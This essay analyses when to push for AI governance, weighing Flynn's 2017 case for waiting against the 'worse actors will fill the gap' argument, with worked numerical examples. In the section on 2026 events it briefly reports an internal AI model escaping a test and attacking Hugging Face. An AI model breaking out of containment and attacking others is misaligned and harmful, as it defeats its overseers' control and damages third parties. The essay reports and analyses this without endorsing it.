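# Restraint or speed in building governance for powerful AI, and the argument that worse actors will fill the gap

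## The question and the 2017 exchange that framed it

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the debate about it now concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and do many other tasks, whereas older systems did one job. People who worry about what the most capable models might do disagree about when to try to shape the rules for them. Some would wait until it is clearer which rules would help. Others reply that if they wait, people who care less about getting the rules right will shape them instead. AI companies and governments have used the same argument to justify building AI quickly.

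Governments write the binding rules, but companies decide what to train, what to test for and when to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such practices are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law. Researchers supply evidence, but training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot repeat the work, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Campaigners, think tanks and lobbyists draft proposals and press legislators to adopt them. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that the architecture of a technology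 works as a kind of regulation, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this point to AI. Engineers and product managers therefore make rules for AI even in a country with no AI statute.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI models improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and evidence about risks is slow to arrive. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which legislating early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Compute thresholds are one of their examples. Some rules use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide what its developer must do about risk. Developers have since learned to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and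 a threshold that counts only training can miss that gain. Even slow lawmaking can be criticized as hasty. The European Union's AI Act took several years to draft, and many people still thought it rushed and too early, according to one expert on the panel behind *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of the future of European AI policy.

### Two questions about speed

"Speed" has two meanings in this debate. The first is about the timing of governance, and whether to take part in AI policy while the questions are still open, in order to shape the answers (early influence), or hold back until it is clearer which policy would help (waiting). The second is about the pace of the technology, and whether one developer or many should slow the advance of AI capabilities (slowing) or push on as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals (racing). A position on one doesn't settle the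 other, and each of the four combinations has someone who holds it or something close to it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, wants early rules and slow development. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a response to the policies that AI companies published for the 2023 British summit, Soares called on governments to limit computing power, monitor chips and halt progress in chip-making, and argued that AI progress should stop until someone has dealt with the risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, comes closest to wanting early rules and fast development. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Vaishnaw commends tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a model reaches a specific ability.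 Vaishnaw also asks for work on the gaps in risk management "alongside innovation" and for fair access to computing power and data, which is a call for growth more than for a race.

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn (2017) advised against most concrete policy proposals for the time being, but thought that people could already urge governments to avoid arms races. The remaining combination, late rules and fast building, is harder to attribute to a named person. Barnett belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and complains in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value there. This puts Barnett on the side of fast building, but does not commit Barnett to late rules.

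Treating the two questions as one is misleading because the warning that someone worse will step in can refer to a lobbyist who drafts a bill or to a company that trains a model. Evidence that a rival developer would fill a gap in the market is little help in predicting who would replace an absent participant at a committee hearing.

### The Collingridge dilemma and path dependence

The timing problem is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can still control a young technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the meantime,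 firms, workers and customers adapt to the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

The car was one of Collingridge's own cases. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) named dust as the main cause of feeling against cars in Britain. According to Hansard (1908), the record of the British Parliament, the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public highways any vehicle that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on the flat, because fast cars threw up dust and destroyed the road surface. A ban would have been comparatively easy then, but it would have been aimed at dust. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, society started to clean up pollution from cars only after it had put millions of dirty ones on the road.

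As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also points out, Collingridge did not think the dilemma proved that control must always come too early or too late, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. According to Genus and Stirling, his answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct. This meant keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few large ones, and attending to the control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, heavy capital costs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI fits at least the last two, since developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres for it.

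The record is also better than a strict reading of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well where the mechanism of harm was already familiar (a new kind of engine still emits known gases) and where engineers could build precaution into equipment and training, as in civil aviation. The article finds more trouble with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to present all three difficulties. However, *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, whereas space travel and the early internet opened new territory. Lawmakers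 therefore start with some authority over AI, even though they lack knowledge about it.

Path dependence is the broader idea that early choices become hard to reverse. It applies to laws, institutions and reputations as well as to machines. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* gives the example of biofuels. Policymakers had inconclusive evidence about how sustainable the fuels were and were unsure which values to judge them by, so they did not adapt their policies to protect sustainability. Meanwhile, the sugar industry gained firm control over the production technology and over how people described its benefits. People who advise restraint often appeal to path dependence, but in this case the path became harder to change while officials hesitated.

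### Flynn's case for waiting

Both sides of that thought appear in a September 2017 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site for the movement. Flynn worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. He had led recruitment there for over a year and managed the AI strategy programme. He was writing career advice in a personal capacity, and in passing he reported a "wide consensus" in the community, which he shared, that it was important not to propose concrete AI policy prematurely, apart from a few robust recommendations. He gave no numbers, so this was one well-placed person's impression.

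His main reason was that nobody knew which policies to push for, such as whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should found a national AI lab, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. Flynn thought the answers depended on larger questions, such as how arms races work and whether one actor or several would end up with advanced AI. He thought researchers had not yet put these questions into a form that others could study. He called the work of doing so "disentanglement research", a term he admitted making up, and thought very few people were any good at it. Ordinary political instincts were not much help. He had heard at least minimally plausible arguments, all of which he found very counter-intuitive, that openness and antitrust law might do harm in this area and that invasive surveillance and corporate concentration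 might do good.

Path dependence made a wrong guess hard to correct. A group that has recently lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to get the opposite passed, and Flynn thought an arms race was much easier to start than to stop.

He exempted three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research between governments, based in fairly neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, replied that arms races are probably bad, but that there are many imaginable ways to avoid one and nobody knew which was best. A big joint project might leak information or politicise the subject. Another possibility was to pay existing developers to accept inspections, but that had its own drawbacks.

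In the meantime, Flynn told readers to build skills, take relevant degrees and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could mobilise quickly once the direction became clear. He warned that the window for doing so might be very narrow. The plan relies on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and works only if the direction becomes clear before the window closes. One commenter in the same thread doubted that it would, arguing that some interventions might be useful only within the next one to five years and that the research might never make the goals clear enough. The commenter thought it plausible that people would do better to "start iterating and create feedback loops".

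### The reply

The fullest objection came from a commenter using the name klevanoff, who agreed with most of the post but disputed the consensus. Klevanoff argued that certainty is not coming, because AI strategy is full of "wicked problems", a planning term for problems too tangled to have a definitive solution. On this view, confidence in many recommendations will stay fairly low however long people study them, and at some point more study is no longer worthwhile.

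Delay also does direct harm. The reply compares it to the years before governments introduced sanitary standards, when people died for lack of them. This argument holds even if there is no rival, but it assumes that some policy would have worked, and Flynn's difficulty was finding one.

klevanoff next argued that delay lets other actors make relative gains for the policies they favour, and thought most of those actors less concerned with rigour and welfare. Where early choices are hard to reverse, their gains could do more damage than a careful group's mistakes. The reply lists signs that policy was coming regardless: China had released a national AI strategy a few months before, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for a new AI programme, and policymakers had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI's strategic importance. Inaction by AI strategists would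 therefore not mean an absence of policy; "it will mean the implementation of less considered policy." The signs are good evidence that policy was coming, but readers had only the word of a commenter who claimed an inside vantage point that it would be worse without the strategists. The reply is an early statement of the vacuum argument, the claim that if a careful actor abstains, a less careful one takes its place.

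Klevanoff also argued that influence would accumulate even if every law were easy to undo. Policymaking runs on informal networks and reputations, and people who gain standing early tend to have more of it later. Those who arrive after the subject has become ideological may have little influence. Flynn's career advice partly answers this point, but an official who recommends nothing for years is unlikely to earn the kind of reputation Klevanoff describes.

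It also matters whether officials first encounter AI as a safety problem or as a source of military advantage, because first impressions tend to weigh heavily on later judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. And if proposals are published early, critics and supporters can improve them long before they become law.

The final claim is that if some mistakes are hard to avoid, it is better to make reversible ones early and learn from them than to make them for the first time when the consequences are more severe. Klevanoff conceded that people may not know in advance which actions are reversible, so he suggested research on path dependence in policymaking. The claim about mistakes is in slight tension with the claim about influence, because early standing is valuable if early moves last, but early mistakes do little harm only if they can be undone. The two claims can both be true if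 reputations outlast the laws that earned them. But a group that lobbies for a law and then finds it was wrong has tied its reputation to the mistake, which is the case Flynn had in mind.

The two writers disagreed less than it first appears. Klevanoff explicitly was not calling for immediate action, but asked how much uncertainty the community would accept before acting. Both believed that early choices would constrain later ones. Flynn feared that his own side would make mistakes and be stuck with them, while klevanoff feared being stuck with mistakes made by others.

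Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed" above its summary. The label has no explanation, so it cannot be read as a concession to klevanoff. Flynn may have abandoned the case for waiting, the career advice, or only an outdated description of the field.

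## Reasons to wait and reasons to act early in AI policy

When Flynn and klevanoff disagreed in 2017, few politicians had given AI much thought. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Groups worried about the most advanced systems saw a policy window, a short period when lawmakers are ready to act, and worked hard to use it. By the end of 2024 there was a track record to debate, but it can't settle the question by itself because nobody can observe what would have happened if those groups had held back.

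### The case that advocates moved too soon

Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that safety campaigners had used their opportunity badly. Leicht, then a doctoral researcher and a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, accepted that the risks were real but thought two years of campaigning had achieved little. He doubted that the campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely to pass by 2028. They had raised awareness, but he expected awareness to grow anyway, since AI would probably do medium-sized harm before it did very large harm.

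The campaigns had also done harm, first to the credibility of the groups behind them. A group that wants strict rules for systems nobody has built must describe what those systems might do. Leicht granted that most organisations hedged carefully, but in short meetings and press coverage the hedges were lost and people remembered the frightening scenarios. His example was AI that helps people make pathogens. Some decision-makers came away thinking this danger was closer than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, the groups that had relied on the scenario lost credibility.

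Events in 2026 offer some support for both waiting and acting early. That summer an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Locked Down*, Leicht counts the attack among the signs that AI is outside anyone's control. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed why the hack reached the public when years of talk about extinction had not. This roughly fits Leicht's prediction that a real incident would persuade people. But the podcast also noted that Nate Soares had appeared with Tucker Carlson that September, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with Joe Rogan. Both had been giving warnings for years, and those audiences were evidently still willing to hear them. Officials may be less forgiving. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), President Trump dismissed talk of risks to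 humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

Leicht also argued that companies get the paperwork from a rule on the first day, while the harm it should prevent is years off, so nobody's life visibly improves. A rule can also do damage in areas its drafters did not consider. A National Law Review article sceptical of state AI laws cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. AI developers also supply other firms, so a similar effect is possible.

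Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for safety legislation, answered in 2025 that the costs are small next to what is at stake. He put them at about $1 billion a year for the whole industry and $60 million for the government. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at a deliberately low $1 million per life. The result depends almost entirely on the 0.1%, which he assumed for illustration. He was also answering a different question from Leicht's, since a rule can be well worth its cost and still win no votes.

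### Whether early fights create opponents

The third cost Leicht described was political. In California, critics of SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, mostly remained opposed even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and which attacks worked. Allies could also be a liability. The endorsement of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA let opponents portray the bill's supporters as people with jobs to protect. Elsewhere, safety groups faced the opposite accusation, that they were helping the leading developers capture their regulators, because both wanted extensive testing.

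Green-Lowe thought this confused sequence with cause. Opposition appears after someone introduces a bill because until then there is nothing to oppose, so waiting would only have delayed it. The large technology companies already employ lobbyists for unrelated fights over copyright, electricity and privacy, and at least one of those lobbyists would notice an AI bill moving through Congress. Critics would also have questioned whether the people who warned of catastrophe meant it if they had gone years without drafting a law.

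AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives him some support, since it describes large parts of the tech industry fighting SB 1047 with all their might even though the bill covered only a very narrow class of models. But Leicht would expect this too. Telling the two accounts apart would require comparing opposition to the next bill in two similar legislatures, one where an earlier bill had been fought and defeated and one where that had not happened. Neither writer offers such a comparison.

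If opponents learn from a first fight, advocates should learn from it too, as Green-Lowe emphasized. But the side with more money and more permanent staff probably learns more.

Green-Lowe partly agreed with Leicht about partisanship. In the discussion under his own essay, he called it careless to have pushed for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which by its nature had the backing of only one party. He would have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every bill. So he accepted that early action had done some political harm, but he blamed the way people went about it, while Leicht blamed the timing.

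Leicht's argument assumes that AI becomes more dangerous fairly smoothly, so that smaller accidents give warning and another policy window opens in time. He conceded that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps, and that his case is less persuasive if they are right. By his reasoning, anyone who thought this was the only window should have pushed harder than the advocates did. He recommended AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and other governments set up to test models, to everyone else. The institutes had met little resistance and gathered expertise, and they would have influence when lawmakers next took an interest. This approach offers some early influence but leaves binding rules for later.

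### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, philosophers at Oxford, gave a more general reason for holding back, which they named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning groups can each take a step alone, such as publishing a draft bill, and the step would in fact do harm. Even if most of the groups correctly decide against it, the step still happens if one group gets it wrong. If five groups each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that all five refrain is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. This can happen even if every group is careful, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for the rest. The philosophers proposed that a group in this position should give weight to the others' judgement and be slow to act where the others have declined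 to.

The curse applies to some steps in AI policy more than others. It has little bearing on legislation that needs a majority, because no advocacy group can enact a law alone. It applies much better to drafts, open letters and public warnings, which are the kinds of thing Leicht thought had lost advocates their credibility. The 67% figure also holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same reports and share the same funders will tend to be wrong together, and if they always were, the figure would drop to 20%.

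This remedy can also block good steps, because a norm that nobody moves until all agree gives each group a veto. If five groups each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging a useful proposal, at least one would block it 67% of the time. Industry lobbyists, meanwhile, would not be bound by the norm.

### Unsure policies, unlearned skills and too few senior people

Green-Lowe was mainly answering people who wanted to spend a few more years on research before doing much advocacy. One of their reasons, which Flynn also gave, was that nobody yet knows which policies would help. Green-Lowe replied that deep uncertainty is appropriate only at the very start of a field. It might have been premature for Gregor Mendel to propose laws on biodiversity, when people were still working out what made species differ, but it would be silly to say today that nobody knows whether wetlands help biodiversity.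 He thought AI governance had passed that early stage. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to check with at least one other party before deploying a billion-dollar model. That party could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or an internal safety researcher whom the law protects from retaliation.

It is hard to object to that, but Flynn's doubts were about larger questions, such as strict liability for accidents. Green-Lowe favoured stronger liability or some form of regulation. His argument shows that a person can be unsure about the large questions and still know of a few rules worth having, but it doesn't show which version of liability or regulation is right.

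He had a better answer to the worry that technical change will make any law obsolete. Waiting helps with this only if the technology will be easier to regulate later, and he expected it to be changing faster by then. His group's model bill would have created an office to revise its technical thresholds. Even if a law became obsolete, it would have protected people in the meantime, so delay makes sense only if an obsolete law would do active harm.

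Others held that the movement had not yet learned how to lobby. Green-Lowe replied that people learn politics by practising it. Most of those who understood the risks were computer scientists or philosophers, and writing more papers would not make them good advocates. Beginners could start in a state legislature or on less controversial bills.

The last objection was that there were too few senior people to staff a large effort. He thought money would fix most of this, because experienced lobbyists have mortgages and will not join an organisation with six months of funding. He wanted donors to commit for several years and to pay recruiters, whose fee he put at about 20% of a new employee's salary. The advice may well be sound, but he was asking donors to double or triple the budget of every group like his own.

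His reasoning depended on how long regulation would take. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support from both parties might produce working regulations by October 2027. But no such support existed, and if advocates first needed three years to build it, the rules would start to change what companies did some time in 2030. By then, he feared, AI companies might be too powerful, or too deeply involved in military operations, for a government to give them orders.

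### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between legislating too early and too late. The dilemma is harder than it sounds because waiting provides only some of the evidence legislators need. Evidence about the risks accumulates whether or not anyone legislates, but evidence about which rules work comes mostly from trying them. One country can wait and learn from another's law, but if every country waits, they will learn little about which rules work.

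In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht looked for signs that lawmakers could use to judge in advance what kind of AI to regulate, and found no good ones. Where companies put their computing power reveals little, because the same chips work for almost any method. Outsiders sometimes learn of a research breakthrough only once it is in a product. The effects of AI on jobs, growth and safety are much easier to read, but they may arrive too late, because systems might stay just short of transformative for many months until a fairly small gain in ability made them transformative. He concluded that nobody knew enough to pass comprehensive regulation, and that by the time they did it might be too late. He still opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, because governments might suddenly need to act.

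Delay can also make the eventual decision harder. Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, argued that social media showed it is close to impossible to catch up with harmful business models once they have taken hold. Sound policy also needs voters who can hold politicians to account and states able to carry out what they decide, and Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, worried that advanced AI might disrupt both. If so, by the time better information arrives, the government may be less able to use it.

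### Leicht's later position

By early 2025 Leicht had moved some way from the advice to pick a better moment. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* attributed the successes of 2023 to first impressions. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates when he knew little about AI, and Britain went on to found a safety institute and host an international summit. This is the effect klevanoff had predicted in 2017, and it counts in favour of having acted early. Leicht argued that nobody could repeat it, because politicians now believed they understood AI and could look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047.

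He warned against what he called poisoned wins, such as backing a sprawling state bill for one good clause and then taking the blame for the rest. But he did not think advocates could wait for a disaster to change minds, as Three Mile Island had done for nuclear power. AI might go well until its first serious accident, which could itself be the catastrophe.

In January 2026, Leicht (2026) expected the next opening for AI policy in the United States to come just after the November midterm elections and close around late 2027, as presidential candidates began to want AI as a campaign issue. He argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Congress would act mainly because it felt it had to do something, so he advised people to spend the months before the opening working out good versions of laws that politicians would want anyway, such as those on child safety or jobs. He repeated the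 forecast that summer in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*.

Leicht's expectations about Congress look fairly accurate so far. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Leicht also thought the president would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on, but that now looks doubtful. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, described Trump in September as resisting calls for a slowdown, and Wiblin points out that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Congress may therefore be open to strong rules that the president would block.

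After the election, Leicht (2026) discussed pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without halting them. He expected governments to try it before long and wanted people to work out the mechanisms now, or "policymakers will reach for a flawed version tomorrow." This is very close to klevanoff's reply to Flynn. Leicht remains cautious about spending political capital, which he would save for a moment when a policy can pass, but he wants the policy drafted early.

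### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, develop a similar idea into a programme for governments, which would avoid heavy rules for now but immediately spend a great deal on building the ability to write and enforce good ones later. They assume that AI might, within ten years, bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them; that a technology with such military uses will come under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers; and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. The case for starting now depends on the last assumption, because a government that could hire its experts and set up secure testing in a month would lose nothing by waiting.

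Their measures are mostly about information and staff:

- Developers would publish what they can about their handling of catastrophic risks and report the sensitive parts to a government office. Independent auditors would later check both the plans and whether companies follow them.
- Employees who tell the government about a serious danger would have protection from retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law.
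- Agencies and allied governments would set up secure ways to share what they learn, and guidance on antitrust law would let companies exchange safety information.
- Regulators, not statutes, would define which models count as "frontier" models. SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.
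- Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests models.
- The government would write security standards to stop foreign states from stealing models, and could make them a condition of federal grants and contracts.
- Public bodies would pay more and hire faster, and might keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies.
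- Congress would not override state AI laws (lawyers call this preemption) until it had decided on a national approach to put in their place.

The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, and would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. They do want to limit harm to innovation, which they consider negligible here. Their example is a reporting rule from the Biden years, since abandoned, that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

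Other writers have reached largely the same conclusion. CFG's *AI Preparedness* picked twenty policies for Europe because each did well in all five futures it considered. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, proposed transparency rules first, then a market for outside assessment, then narrow rules for whatever problems the assessors find. Leicht, Winter and Bullock all want some rules early without wanting slower development.

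Winter and Bullock respond to several objections to their plan. Libertarians may say that a government with new tools will look for ways to use them. Winter and Bullock admit the risk, but argue that reporting duties and better recruitment are hard to abuse, and that legislatures should supervise the agencies. Another objection is that flexible rules can bypass the public, since an agency can change a definition without a vote. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic and undemocratic in an emergency. They take most seriously the objection that officials might use the new capacity to entrench themselves or punish opponents, and they left wider emergency powers out of the plan because of it. Some would leave the job to private regulators, but Winter and Bullock answer that somebody has to license and supervise those regulators, and that only a government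 can compel a company that refuses to comply.

Winter and Bullock also answer critics who want strict licensing or a ban. They think that governments predict technology badly and that the rules governments write are hard to undo. They add that sweeping restrictions can't pass at present.

A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the hard part is deciding when to use the option. Winter and Bullock give no test for this. They cite the fact that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 as a reason to avoid a preemption law that nobody could repeal. It is an equally good reason to doubt that Congress would pass substantive rules when the time came, however well informed it was, and the option is worth little if Congress can't use it. Another reader noted that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal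 Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build up an expert staff that outlasts an election.

Even the light measures have doubters. The essay *AI Regulation* examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautioned against rushing to regulate because proposals often don't fit the problem they are meant to solve. Leicht saw a political weakness in small requests, because a politician who hears that AI may be the most dangerous technology in history, and that the proposed response is a reporting form, has little reason to take up the cause.

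### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a right rule is worth 1 and a wrong rule that sticks is worth −0.5. Capture, in which others settle the policy first to suit themselves, is also worth −0.5. A group that acts now picks the right rule 60% of the time, so acting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. A group that waits always finds the right rule unless capture comes first. If the chance of capture is c, waiting is worth (1 − c) × 1 − c × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5c, which is more than 0.4 as long as c is below 40%.

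Each argument in the debate changes one of these numbers.

| Change to the example | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting wins if capture is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1 − 1.5c | 40% |
| A wrong rule is easy to reverse and costs 0.1 | 0.56 | 1 − 1.5c | 29% |
| Acting now is right only 40% of the time | 0.10 | 1 − 1.5c | 60% |
| People suffer harm worth 0.2 during the delay | 0.40 | 0.8 − 1.5c | 27% |
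| Waiting finds the right rule 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.7 − 1.2c | 25% |
| Waiting teaches nothing, so it is right 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.4 − 0.9c | never |

The last row is an extreme version of Green-Lowe's view of technical change. If the next generation of AI is as hard to regulate as this one, waiting has no benefit. Flynn's view is closer to the third row, where a guess made today is more likely to be wrong than right.

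Radical optionality aims to lower c, the chance of capture. If better-informed and better-staffed agencies would cut that chance from 50% to 30%, the value of waiting would rise from 0.25 to 0.55. Waiting would then be better than acting now if wrong rules are hard to reverse, and about as good (0.55 against 0.56) if they are easy to reverse.

The example so far generously assumes that a group that acts gets its way. A more cautious version assumes that a push for a law succeeds one time in four, and that the group goes back to waiting if it fails. With a 30% chance of capture, never pushing is worth 0.55. If a failed push stirs up opponents and raises the chance of capture to 40%, as Leicht fears, trying is worth 0.40. If the opponents would have appeared anyway, as Green-Lowe believes, the chance stays at 30% and trying is worth 0.51. Waiting is therefore better under either assumption.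 If the chance of capture is 50% to begin with, trying is better under Green-Lowe's assumption, at 0.29 compared with 0.25 for waiting.

Nobody has measured the chance of capture, but there are two reasons to put it well above zero. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that substantial changes to AI policy are coming in any case, and experts told the Associated Press that the leading AI companies appear to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The harm from capture is just as uncertain, and it depends on who does the capturing. If the policy that others would write is merely useless, with a value of 0 instead of −0.5, waiting is the better choice up to a 60% chance that they write it first.

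## The argument that someone worse will take the place

In 2017 klevanoff feared that if AI strategists stayed out of policy, less careful people would write it. Companies make a similar argument for building AI. In Time, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described the argument that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one might control the future, and then disputed it. This vacuum argument needs five premises.

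1. If the careful actor stays out, someone else will fill the place.
2. Whoever fills it will be worse.
3. The difference between the two matters to the outcome.
4. Taking part does not itself add harm on a comparable scale.
5. The careful actor stays careful after joining.

People often state the first premise and leave their listeners to supply the rest. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defending arms exports in July 2002. Blair said that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply." He did not claim that the other supplier would be worse, so he showed at most that stopping would be pointless, while the vacuum argument has to show that stopping does harm. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls this kind of defence the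 inconsequence argument and thinks it fails even on its own terms, because the sales do harm the regimes' victims.

Elon Musk gave a similarly short version in June 2025, when he explained why he had started an AI company after years of warning about AI. He said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not." The quotation comes from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

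### How likely replacement has to be

Suppose a careful person in some post would cause 6 units of harm, a worse person would cause 10, and leaving the post empty would cause none. Suppose also that joining adds 1 unit, because another capable participant speeds up the work or makes it look respectable. Joining then causes 7 units of harm. The expected harm from staying out is 10 times the chance that the worse person takes the post, so joining is better only if that chance is above 70%. If the added harm is 3, the threshold rises to 90%. If it is 5, joining causes 11 units and is worse even if replacement is certain.

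If the careful actor would cause harm *c*, the worse one would cause harm *w*, and taking part adds further harm *a*, then taking part lowers expected harm only if the chance of replacement exceeds (*c* + *a*)/*w*.

Doubts about the other premises also raise the threshold. If the replacement is as likely to be careful as careless, the expected harm from replacement falls from 10 to 8, and the threshold rises from 70% to about 88%. If there is instead an even chance that the careful actor becomes careless after joining, the expected harm from joining is 9 and the threshold is 90%. The argument can still hold under either doubt alone, but not under both, because the expected harm from joining would then be 9, compared with 8 from not joining even if replacement were certain.

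Different assumptions can also strengthen the case for joining. An actor careful enough to cause harm of 3 instead of 6 needs only a 40% chance of replacement to justify joining. Leaving some places empty causes harm too, as when nobody on a safety committee understands the subject. If that harm is 2, the original threshold falls from 70% to about 63%.

On the first premise, people may overestimate how quickly someone else will take the place. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness in 1930 alone. She also thinks that countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between them. She concludes that economic forces drive technology less strongly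 than people suppose. This is a fair warning about technologies in general, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where several companies are already spending enormous sums to be first and nobody would expect a gap to last eleven years.

### A vacancy and an open field

This arithmetic applies to a vacancy, such as one job or one contract, where whoever takes it keeps somebody else out. Frontier AI seems different, because one actor's entry doesn't exclude another. A careless company can still train large models after a careful one starts, and a lobbyist can still lobby after a safety group publishes an essay.

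With the same numbers, a careless company operating alone causes harm 10. If a careful one enters, the total becomes 10 + 6 + 1 = 17, unless the newcomer changes how the careless one behaves. To justify entering, it would have to cut its rival's harm by more than 7, or 70%. This sum is a little unfair to the newcomer, since it replaces the careless company for each customer it wins from it. But most of its case has to rest on influence, because rivals might copy its safety methods or regulators might listen to it. Anthropic defends its place at the frontier partly in this way.

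Influence can reach many rivals at once, which gives it one advantage over displacement. If five careless companies together cause 50 units of harm, a newcomer that causes 7 needs to reduce their harm by only 14% to offset its own. Someone who thinks safety practices spread easily could reasonably accept the argument when there are many rivals and reject it when there is only one.

There can also be vacancies within an open field. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but thinks that OpenAI would probably destroy the world without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. The researcher's job is a vacancy because OpenAI would hire someone else to do it, but OpenAI's position isn't one, because Google is already in the field. A cautious engineer might therefore have a decent reason to work at a company even if the company had no good reason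 to exist.

Defenders of the argument can answer that there is only one place to fill, if the first company to build a superhuman system gets to decide what happens next. It would then matter a great deal which company that was. The strength of this answer depends on how far ahead the winner would be. If several companies reach the same abilities within months of each other, being first does not keep the others out.

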